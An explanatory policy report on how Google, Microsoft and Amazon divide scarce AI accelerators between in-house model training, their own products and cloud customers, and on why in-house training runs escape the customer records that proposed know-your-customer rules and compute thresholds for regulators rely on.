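# How large cloud companies allocate chips and approve training runs in-house, and whether their records could serve regulators

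## What is in-house training, and why does it leave no customer record?

In-house training means that a company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers it controls, rather than ones it rents from another firm. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all do this. Each is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres. Each is also a cloud seller that rents out computing capacity over the internet, a product maker that runs its own services, such as search, office software or online shopping, and a model developer that trains AI models, such as Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen.

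All three roles need accelerators, which are chips for AI calculations. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google also designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A company may set some machines aside for one purpose, but it cannot rent an accelerator to a customer while its own researchers are using it, so someone has to decide how to allocate them.

Some researchers, and for a time the US government, have wanted to oversee the most powerful AI models through the cloud companies that rent chips to developers. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use. When it trains its own model, there is no customer, so there is no customer record. The company still keeps internal records, but outsiders know little about them.

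### Measuring a training run

A training run is a job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Its size is measured by compute, the field's word for computing work or the capacity to do it. The two common units are the chip-hour and the FLOP. A chip-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour, whether or not the user keeps it busy. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second.

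Cloud companies bill for accelerators by the hour. The policy researchers Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can therefore work out a customer's total FLOP from data it already has. The conversion is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of use

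Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the job achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, or about 130 million chip-hours. That looks high, because the fastest version of the H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training, and with that peak the formula gives about 38,000 chips. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the chip and the job.

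Developers try out designs and repeat steps before they have a finished model, and Egan and Heim put the total compute of a development project at two to four times that of the training itself. A customer's bill covers all of this work, so it sets an upper limit on the size of any single run.

Lawmakers set thresholds on these totals to decide which models are subject to special duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used 10^26, as did California's later law on frontier developers.

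### What a know-your-customer rule requires

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its clients are and to keep or report that information. The model comes from banking. US law requires banks to identify their clients and the people behind them, examine risky clients more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some clients then began splitting their transactions to keep each one under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

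In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. The preamble to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the problem as foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move to new ones before anyone can trace them. The rule would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which clients run software of their choice. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

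The full text of the proposed rule is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The table compares the fields the rule would require with those Egan and Heim suggested a few months earlier for clients who use very large amounts of compute.

| Field of the customer record | Commerce Department draft, 2024 (foreign customers) | Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 (very large users) |
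|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Business name and any other trading names, main address, country of organisation, email, telephone | Also proof of incorporation, directors, board members, tax number |
| Beneficial owner | Names of people with substantial control or at least 25% ownership | Also date of birth, nationality, home address, identity number |
| Payment | Means and source, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Source of funds, if unclear |
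| Contract | An "account", meaning a formal business relationship with a record of transactions | Contract changes that take a client over the threshold |
| Location | Places of use; internet addresses, with date and time of access | Internet addresses and data flows that point to a country of concern |
| Usage | Separate report on large training runs | Continuous high-level monitoring, chiefly of chip-hours |
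| Stated purpose | Not among the identity fields | A general description of what the compute is for |

Providers would have had to keep the identity records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. The draft had a large, deliberate gap. Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule did not apply to that account, so an American laboratory could have rented any number of chips without entering the scheme.

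Providers currently collect less customer data than the table suggests. Companies that commented on an earlier version told the Bureau of Industry and Security that US providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. The process is different for very large customers, who negotiate individual contracts.

The proposal appears to have stalled. The latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, is the end of public consultation on 29 April 2024. AGORA, whose copy of the text dates from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. The reports on training runs rested on the October 2023 executive order, which *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes as repealed. The identity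 checks rested on a separate order of January 2021.

A different rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Cloud companies will have to find out where their clients' parent companies are based. That is much narrower than keeping a file on every foreign client, and the rule does not seem to cover an American hyperscaler's own research division.

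### The cloud company as a checkpoint

The academic proposals go further than the Commerce Department did. Egan and Heim want the government to set a threshold in FLOP, high enough to catch only a handful of developers. Providers would add up each client's chip-hours and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A client that reached it without a completed identity check would lose access. Providers would also report clients who matched a government list of high-risk features, such as close ties to a country of concern. This has an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip sold abroad.

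Heim and colleagues expand this into four tasks for what they call compute providers: securing the models on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing the rules by refusing service. For verification, the most technical of these, a provider would ask a customer to declare what a large job was for, then compare the declaration with signs such as the number of chips, how steadily they run and how much traffic passes between them. Training a large model leaves a different pattern from serving a finished model to users. In one set of experiments that they cite, software told apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers in this field had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5% error rate could mean too many false reports to a regulator.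 A provider also cannot normally check a declaration against the customer's code and data, because it has promised not to inspect them.

All of this requires a provider that acts as an intermediary between the developer and the state, and both papers note that hyperscalers often do not play that role. Egan and Heim write that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use in line with the scheme, but leave this to further research. They add that the government would probably need new legal authority to cover internal use, since the 2021 order concerns cloud services.

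Heim and colleagues are firmer, arguing that a company should not be able to escape regulation by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include firms like Meta, which mostly supply computing power to themselves. They also recognise that a provider which shares a developer's interests is poorly suited to monitoring it, and they warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the two are one firm or close partners. They propose more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer run, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

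These are good reasons to include in-house training, but they are less help in working out how to do it. Heim and colleagues rate billing data, such as the type of hardware and the hours of use, as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, presumably because the provider measures the usage. In an in-house run, the developer also measures the usage, so much of that assurance is lost. The company does gain one kind of access, because it can freely read its own researchers' code and data.

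### The same run, inside and outside

Suppose a Canadian laboratory wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and asks an American hyperscaler for 60,000 chips over 90 days. As Egan and Heim note, customers who want thousands of accelerators usually have to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider learns of the project before it starts. Its staff check that the laboratory exists and can pay. Under the 2024 draft, they would also have had to verify the laboratory's owners and keep the evidence.

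The two sides then sign a contract that fixes the number and type of chips, the dates and the price. During the run, the provider meters the chip-hours and sends invoices. The laboratory's payments are recorded in both companies' accounts and at a bank. The provider has reason to count carefully because it wants to charge for every hour, and the laboratory has reason to check the count because it does not want to pay for hours it never had. If a regulator later doubted the laboratory's description of the run, it could compare that description with the provider's separate records.

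When the hyperscaler's own research division trains the same model on the same chips, nobody signs a contract, because a company cannot contract with itself. Nobody checks the division's identity or asks who owns it. No invoice goes to an outside party, and no money passes through a bank. The division is also not a customer under the 2024 draft, however many chips it uses, because the text that AGORA reproduces defines a customer as someone who "contracts with" a provider to create or maintain an account.

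Some research arms are, or once were, separate companies. DeepMind, for example, was a British firm when Google bought it in 2014. If a foreign subsidiary signed a formal agreement to use its American parent's cloud, the draft's definitions could be read to make it a foreign customer, with an identity file like any other. The department wrote the rule with hackers in mind and probably didn't intend this. A regulator would learn little from such a file anyway, because the parent would control both parties to the agreement.

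What remains after an in-house run is some combination of four internal records:

- **Allocation decision:** someone gives the division a number of chips for a period. This does part of the work of the contract.
- **Approval:** a manager or committee agrees that this particular run may go ahead, perhaps with a statement of its purpose.
- **Job log:** the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records where the job ran and when it started and stopped. This is the nearest thing to the customer's metered usage.
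- **Ledger entry:** the finance department charges the cost to a budget, which may or may not be the research division's.

Outsiders must largely infer how complete these records are at any given company. A company operating 60,000 chips needs software that tracks which job is on which machine, and its accountants have to record the cost somewhere. But management can choose whether to require written approval for each large run and whether to charge the division that used the chips. Heim and colleagues report that no major provider has published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, even for paying customers.

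## How does Google divide its chips between research, products and cloud customers?

Most of what outsiders know about how Google divides its AI chips comes from its executives' answers to investors. Google had fewer chips than it wanted for much of 2026, and financial analysts repeatedly asked who would not get enough. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, have described a planning process, an order of priority and one rough figure for the resulting split. They have given few of the numbers outsiders would need to check whether these three are consistent.

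Google's chips are competed for mainly by Google Cloud, Google DeepMind (the research laboratory that develops Gemini), and products such as Search, YouTube and the Gemini app. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also uses some.

### From forecast to allocation

Ashkenazi described the process at a Morgan Stanley investor conference in March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). She said the company first adds up demand from every part of the business and from outside customers. It then works out how much computing capacity that demand requires and what it would cost, which yields the year's capital budget. For 2026, she gave a budget of $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice what Alphabet spent in 2025.

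Google then estimates what each use of the capacity will bring in. Ashkenazi places these uses on a continuum from near, fairly certain returns to distant ones, such as Waymo's five or ten years ago. She looks at operational measures as well as financial ones. Gemini is harder to place on this continuum because a better model may help Search, Cloud and the app at once. She called the models a "foundational layer" for the whole company, but did not explain how Google estimates the return on a training run.

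The company then tracks the results "on a very frequent basis". If one area has more demand than expected, Google can move capacity to it. This is practical because Google mostly runs its own work on TPUs, so a machine that serves Search today can run other work next month. Ashkenazi called this fungibility "incredibly important".

Reallocation matters because Google's total supply of chips changes slowly. Pichai said in October that the chips available today reflect choices he made in 2024, and that planning runs two to three years ahead, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). More money does not shorten the wait by much, because it takes time to build data centres and get components from suppliers. Alphabet had raised its 2026 budget twice by July, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Ashkenazi still described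 demand as outpacing investment. For most of the year, then, extra chips for one group had to come largely from another.

Pichai takes part in allocating compute himself. He said in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, that Google had always had a compute budget but that the shortage was now acute. He said he spends "a dedicated hour a week" thinking about it in detail, and that he would know how many compute units each project and team was using, "or at least I have that information".

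This is useful for oversight because it means Google already compiles its chip use by project and by team, in a form its chief executive can read. It doesn't show that Google could as easily produce a figure for a single training run, because Pichai did not define a compute unit and a project the size of Gemini presumably contains many runs. He also described only an hour of his own time, which is less than a formal weekly review with minutes and recorded decisions.

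Pichai told Collison that he looked forward to AI helping him with allocation. He said the models were already capable enough, and the remaining obstacle was getting all the data "connected and flowing through". The figures he sees therefore probably come from several systems that are not yet integrated.

### Research comes first, according to Pichai

Pichai gave the clearest statement of Google's priorities on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), on 29 April. Michael Nathanson, an analyst, asked how he chose between internal and external projects when capacity was short. Pichai said he starts with what research and development needs to build frontier models, meaning the most capable models at any time. In practice this is the compute for Google DeepMind, which he called "a foundation for everything we do". Long-range plans for core areas such as Search and YouTube, and for Cloud, come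 next. He added that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

On the second-quarter earnings call in July, he again put research first, this time describing the priority as "what it takes to continue AGI development at the frontier" (Alphabet, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Google had just started what Pichai called its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model.

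The July answers also show that, within Cloud, Google prefers to use its chips to run its own models for business customers, through services such as Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI. Customers who want the chips themselves have lower priority. Pichai said that Google was increasingly looking to place TPUs in those customers' own data centres, or in other companies' buildings, such as those in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. That leaves more of Google's own capacity for developing and running Gemini.

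By October Pichai was more open about the cost, telling Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast that DeepMind's frontier work has first priority for compute and that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" at Cloud as a result. He also said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027. 龙's longer Chinese account of the interview, *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, reports that he called sufficient compute for the frontier non-negotiable, with everything else arranged around it. EconoTimes notes that he gave no estimate of the lost revenue, the capacity that research receives or the number of customers affected.

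DeepMind's leadership changed between the two statements. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff about changes at the laboratory on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, has since taken over, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. Someone else now presumably argues DeepMind's case for chips, but Pichai described the same priority before and after the change.

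Research has first claim on chips when Google makes its plans, but that priority has limits. The most important is that Google can't easily take back chips it has promised to customers in long-term contracts. Pichai told Collison that anything Google commits to a customer is "sacrosanct". These commitments are growing. In July, Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in contracted sales not yet recorded as revenue, and Ashkenazi expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years. That is roughly $260 billion, or $32 billion a quarter, compared with Cloud's total revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter. The comparison is loose because the backlog includes TPU systems that Google sells outright and services that need few accelerators. Even so, Google has already promised customers a good part of the capacity it is now building.

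The other limit is that somebody has to decide how many chips research needs. Pichai starts from the number required to compete, which is a matter of judgement and depends on how fast frontier AI is advancing. In 龙's rendering of the October interview, he said that some constraint is good for AI researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient methods, such as ones that use less memory, so he does not mean that they get whatever they ask for.

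### Why Cloud can still get half

Ashkenazi told the March conference that "approximately half or just over half" of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to Cloud. This is consistent with putting research first, because each group's share also depends on how much it requests. Google could meet a small research request first and still have most of its supply left for a larger request from Cloud.

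Suppose that Google has 100 units of capacity for a year and receives requests for 140. The numbers below are invented.

| Who wants capacity | Request | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers with signed contracts | 35 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 | 25 |
| Search, YouTube and other products | 30 | 22 |
| New Cloud business | 50 | 18 |

DeepMind receives everything it asked for. Cloud receives 53 units but also has the largest shortfall, at 32 units. Pichai could truthfully say that research came first and that Cloud had given up revenue, and Ashkenazi could also say that Cloud got just over half.

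The same allocation could also have resulted if DeepMind had asked for 50 units and Pichai had decided that 25 were enough to compete. He could still say that research came first, because it received all he thought it needed, but the researchers would say that they had lost half their chips to Cloud. An outsider would need to see both the requests and the allocations to tell the two cases apart, and Google publishes neither.

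A changing share can mislead in a similar way. If Google's total capacity doubled while DeepMind's share fell from 30% to 25%, DeepMind would have two-thirds more compute than before. Alphabet's capital spending roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, so it is quite possible that DeepMind has been gaining chips while its share of the total has fallen.

Ashkenazi also did not say whether machine-learning compute means chips, chip-hours, FLOP or money. The split could differ depending on the measure, because a newer chip does far more work in an hour than an older one. Her figure was a plan for the year, made before Alphabet raised its budget. Outsiders do not control most of the chips in Cloud's half. Pichai said in July that, for most Cloud customers, Google uses its chips mainly to run its own models. A company that sends questions to Gemini Enterprise appears in Google's customer records,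 but it is not training a large model.

The figure gives a rough ceiling on DeepMind's share. If about half of the compute went to Cloud as planned, research had to share the rest with Search, YouTube, the Gemini app and Waymo, so DeepMind's share must have been well under half. This is probably the best public estimate of Google's in-house research capacity, but it helps little in estimating the size of a particular training run because Alphabet has not disclosed its total compute.

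### The view from inside the laboratory

Current and former Google researchers described this system less favourably in interviews that Bloomberg published in May 2026 (republished by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*). They said that compute went mostly to people on high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors". Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of today's customers and users with long-term research.

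Andrew Dai, who was a researcher at the laboratory at the time, said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. He said Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that the pool shrinks while a large model is being trained. Dai is the only named source for the pause, and he did not say which model was being trained or how many projects stopped.

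If he is right, the chips for the big run came at least partly from other researchers. This helps to reconcile his account with Pichai's, because Pichai promises compute for frontier models, not for DeepMind scientists working on something else. It makes little difference to those scientists whether the chips went to a Cloud customer or to Gemini.

Dai left Google after running into the same problem. In the summer of 2025 he showed Gemini photographs of a board game and asked who was winning, and it could not tell him. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and founded a start-up called Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and then on Gemini. He thought that even Gemini, the priority project, was getting too little compute for post-training, which refines a model after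 pre-training, and he left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI.

Google's allocation also affects what researchers choose to study. Dai said that researchers who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because managers find those easier to justify. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that people are promised compute and promotion if they join the main effort and warned that "you won't have any accelerators" if they don't.

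Managers can also use chips to retain staff. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, said that Google offered her more compute when she was about to leave to start a company. She left anyway, and said that her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has since obtained about as much compute as Google offered. Ashkenazi's description of forecasts and expected returns does not cover such offers. Either the company reserves some capacity for them, or someone senior can override the plan.

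Goldie also said that she no longer has to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission". She was contrasting a large company with a start-up where she and her co-founder decide, and ten was probably a round number, so her remark shouldn't be read as describing a formal approval chain. It does suggest that a researcher's request passes through several managers, each of whom might leave a record of the decision in an email or a form, though it is unknown whether they do.

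Until 2023 Google had two AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, was run from the top, while researchers at Google Brain pursued their own ideas with little supervision and each had credits to spend on chips in an internal market. Google merged the two in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the year before. Models were also growing, so a meaningful experiment needed more chips than before. It is hard to say how much of the researchers' frustration over lost freedom comes from the merger and how much from the larger models.

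These interviews are better evidence of how researchers experienced the system than of how Google divides its chips. Most of the named researchers had left to found or join start-ups, and founders have reason to tell investors and recruits that they are better off outside Google. None of them would have seen the company-wide plan. But Dai's and Goldie's accounts are specific, and Google's statement to Bloomberg did not dispute them.

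### Has Cloud won?

Some outside analysts think Google no longer follows Pichai's order of priority. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argued in August 2026 that Cloud had won the internal contest for compute, and put DeepMind's chance of regaining the lead in AI at zero. In October the Wall Street Journal reported on a note by Noam Shazeer about a cut in compute allocation. Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

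This view had reasonable support in the summer. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 63% in the first quarter of 2026 and 82% in the second, compared with the same quarters a year earlier, which would be difficult without many more chips. Pichai also conceded in July that Google needed to improve at coding, the ability most in demand, and that it would need a larger base model to compete with the next generation from other laboratories. One might think Google would not have fallen behind if it had really put research first.

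The forecast about the lead, which put the chance at zero, did badly. Within about two months, in October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked first one of Google's Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Carbon. Such rankings change often, and one first place is not a lasting lead, but it suggests the chance was well above zero.

The ranking is much weaker evidence of who gets the chips. Gemini 4 was already in training when SemiAnalysis published its verdict, so Google decided no later than July to give it a large amount of compute. Cloud could have prevailed in later decisions, and the effect would show up only in later models. A laboratory with good methods can also rank first with a modest share of the chips.

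Shazeer's note is just as hard to interpret. A cut for one team could mean that Cloud took the chips, which would support SemiAnalysis's claim. It could also mean that DeepMind's leaders moved them to another research project, as seems to have happened in 2024, and that would be an example of Pichai's policy.

Pichai's statements should also be discounted somewhat. He has to persuade one audience that Google is serious about frontier AI and another that Cloud will keep growing, and saying that research comes first and only supply limits Cloud suits both purposes. Even his admission that Cloud forgoes revenue could also help him, because it offers an explanation for any sales that fall short. Still, he gave the same answer in April, July and October, twice on earnings calls, where misleading investors can have legal consequences.

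It seems likely that the main Gemini runs get their chips first, that Cloud still receives the largest share, and that much of the shortage falls on exploratory research. That would fit the executives' statements and what the former researchers told Bloomberg. But this is an inference, and even one year's figures for requests and allocations could show it to be wrong.

The contest for chips may also be less clear-cut than talk of winners implies, because a successful model creates demand for more of them. 龙 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a flagship model from the same family as Carbon, processed 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 processed in the same period after its release. Much of that work would count as use by Cloud or by Google's own products, even though research created the need for it.

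### Chips hired from other companies

When Google cannot meet demand from its own data centres, it rents capacity from other companies. On a call in July, Ashkenazi said Google would temporarily rent more in the third quarter, until more of its own capacity was ready, and that this would modestly reduce profit margins for a time. Ross Sandler, a Barclays analyst on the same call, referred to a compute deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns AI data centres. Pichai answered the rest of Sandler's question without mentioning SpaceX.

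Pichai described such deals as a way to serve very large Cloud customers who need capacity before Google can build it. Google might pay a high price elsewhere for about six months to keep a customer whose contract will be profitable over several years. Nothing he said suggests that Google trains Gemini on rented machines. The deals could still leave more of Google's own chips available for research, because those customers' work runs on another company's chips.

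In these deals Google is the customer, so the supplier has a customer record, which in-house use does not create. If Google ever trained a model on rented chips, a regulator could compare Google's account of the run with the supplier's. However, the supplier's record would name Google but probably not the Cloud customer whose work ran on the chips. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would not have required the supplier to record even Google's name, because it exempted American customers.

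Google also sells TPU systems, and since the second quarter of 2026 it has delivered some of them to customers' own data centres. Google will have a record of each sale, but once a customer owns the machines, Google may no longer see how many hours they run or what they are used to train.

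## How do Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese cloud companies divide their chips?

Google puts frontier research first, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that its new chips go first to the company's own applications and then to research and product development. Azure, its cloud business, gets what remains. The most detailed evidence about Amazon comes from leaked documents on its retail business. Tencent and Alibaba have discussed how they divide their chips mainly in answers on earnings calls.

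### What Azure gave up

Hood was answering Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley on Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January. Weiss thought investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps more slowly. Hood replied that many investors were linking spending directly to Azure revenue, although Azure gets only some of the chips. Azure's revenue was up 39% on the year before, or 38% at constant exchange rates. Hood said its growth "would have been over 40" if she had given Azure every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters.

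Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so Hood meant the GPUs that arrived between July and December 2025. Some of these clearly went to Microsoft's researchers and to Copilot, its family of AI assistants. Hood also suggested treating the company's Azure forecasts as a guide to "allocated capacity". When chips are scarce, a forecast of Azure's growth partly reflects how many Microsoft has decided to give it.

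The remark is less informative about the number of chips. Microsoft first published Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026, reporting $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). That implies about $22.4 billion a year earlier, so revenue in the December 2025 quarter was probably around $24 billion. On that guess, one percentage point of annual growth was worth about $170 million. Microsoft spent roughly $25 billion on GPUs, CPUs (ordinary processors) and other short-lived equipment in the same quarter.

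Azure could have lost many chips even if it lost little revenue. "Over 40" is only a minimum, and a GPU installed in December had at most a few weeks to bring in revenue before the quarter ended. The remark also leaves out the older GPUs that Copilot and the researchers were already using.

Hood also did not separate Copilot from research among the chips that Azure did not get. This matters more for oversight, because GPUs serving Copilot users run finished models, often OpenAI's, while GPUs lent to Microsoft's researchers may be training new ones.

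Her order is also hard to reconcile with her statement on the same call that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and those for some of its largest customers for all of it. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog. Copilot can't have first claim on chips that Microsoft has already promised to customers. Hood was probably describing how Microsoft divides the capacity that no customer has reserved. If so, Microsoft is free to allocate much less of its supply than its spending figures suggest.

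### How Microsoft weighs one use against another

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said on the same call that "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". His criterion is to get the mix of customers with the highest lifetime value, meaning the profit a customer brings in over the whole relationship. Microsoft might earn more this year by using a GPU for an Azure client than for Copilot subscribers, but the subscribers could be worth more if they stay for ten years and the client leaves after two.

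Research has no customers whose lifetime value Microsoft could estimate. Nadella treated it separately, saying that computing power is itself a form of research spending. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that on the October 2025 call, Microsoft's leadership said the company had to fund its own research and models because these would set it apart in the long run. That sometimes meant turning business away. Microsoft's executives, like Google's, haven't explained how they decide what a training run is worth.

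On Microsoft's call with analysts in April 2026, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS asked whether there was a general framework for dividing new capacity between customers and Microsoft itself. Hood did not give one, but said the company was balancing Azure against its own applications, research and the replacement of old servers. She expected Microsoft to be short of capacity at least through 2026.

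Microsoft can move capacity quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its machines as a "fungible fleet" that could do everything from training models to running databases. Hood said in January that using the fleet more efficiently had let the company move some capacity to Azure, which sold it within the quarter. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported the same thing on a larger scale. But engineers had freed this capacity by running the machines better, so it doesn't show that managers take chips away from a team that still needs them.

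Azure's growth rose from 39% in the December 2025 quarter to 43% in the June 2026 quarter and 48% in the one after that. This rise could have causes other than Microsoft shifting chips from its own researchers to customers. Microsoft added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in the June quarter, and over the year it nearly halved the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use in its largest regions. Azure's results also partly reflect use of Microsoft's own applications. Hood attributed part of Azure's July result to heavier use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's own coding assistant.

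### Chips for Microsoft's own models

Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it a reason to limit how many chips its researchers got. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the agreement capped the size of model Microsoft could train, with the limit set in FLOPS as a rough stand-in for the total compute used in training. A new agreement that October left Microsoft free to build frontier models.

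The old cap is an interesting precedent because Microsoft had to be able to estimate how much compute its training runs used in order to comply. OpenAI presumably wanted some assurance that Microsoft had stayed under the limit, but Goldman and Kahn do not say whether anyone checked.

Microsoft has published a few numbers about its own runs. It trained MAI-1-preview, a language model released in August 2025, on roughly 15,000 H100s, compared with more than 100,000 for xAI's Grok model, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, told employees in September that this was "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things", as Tom Warren reported in The Verge. He promised significant investment in a larger one. In November he declined to tell Goldman and Kahn how many GPUs his team had.

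Suleyman said in the Financial Times' *Microsoft launches 'mid-class' AI model as compute limits bite* that, as of April 2026, Microsoft still lacked the computing power to build models at the very largest scale but expected to have it later in the year. He aimed to reach the state of the art by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

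Timing probably explains part of why Suleyman faced a shortage in April even though Microsoft puts research ahead of Azure. In an interview published in June, Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, he said that Microsoft had decided in early 2025 to build its own frontier models. He attributed the decision to Nadella, Hood, "Brad" (presumably Brad Smith, the company's president) and many others. Large clusters take a long time to plan and build, so the shortage could reflect choices made before that decision. It could also mean that research gets far less than Copilot, since Hood's ranking doesn't show how much each group receives.

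*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, is the clearest evidence of an actual allocation. The division trained the base model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 GPUs, in a cluster that Microsoft operates within Azure. Glenn Lockwood, whose notes draw on the same report, says there were exactly 8,192, all at one site. He adds that the division used half as many for the last phase. A GB200 GPU is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the precision common in training, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s. The computing power of Microsoft's largest published allocation therefore increased by about a third after MAI-1-preview, even though the number of chips nearly halved.

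The report also gives enough detail to estimate the size of the run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each token and each active parameter. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and this one uses about 35 billion of its trillion for any given token.) Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

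That is somewhat below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and far below 10^26. It leaves out all the experiments and the later reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to reason by trial and error. Including these could put the total over the European threshold.

Microsoft has probably allocated more chips to its own models since then. Suleyman (2026) promised a rapid increase in compute over the next year when he announced the model in June in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Nadella said in July that Maia 200, an accelerator Microsoft designed, was supporting both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. An outsider who counted Maia chips would therefore not know how many were used for a customer and how many for Suleyman's team.

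### Amazon's retail business and Project Greenland

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out a very large number of accelerators. Yet in early 2024 some employees in Amazon's retail business waited months for GPUs, and projects in online shopping and logistics could not start. DatacenterDynamics summarises what Business Insider found in internal documents about the delays and Amazon's response, Project Greenland.

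Greenland is a central pool of GPUs that Amazon set up in July 2024, with software to share them among teams. One guideline told staff that GPUs were "too valuable to be given out on a first-come, first-served basis". The process works roughly as follows:

1. A team requests GPUs through Greenland. This has been compulsory since 2025.
2. The team shows that its project has approval for development and is ready to start, and says when it expects the benefits to arrive.
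3. Amazon ranks the requests, chiefly by financial benefit per GPU. It also considers how complete a team's data is, and the guideline allows for "common sense considerations".
4. The projects that rank high enough get GPUs. Greenland tracks how many each project uses and lends out servers that are standing idle.
5. If a more valuable project comes along, Amazon can take GPUs back, even from a project it has already approved.

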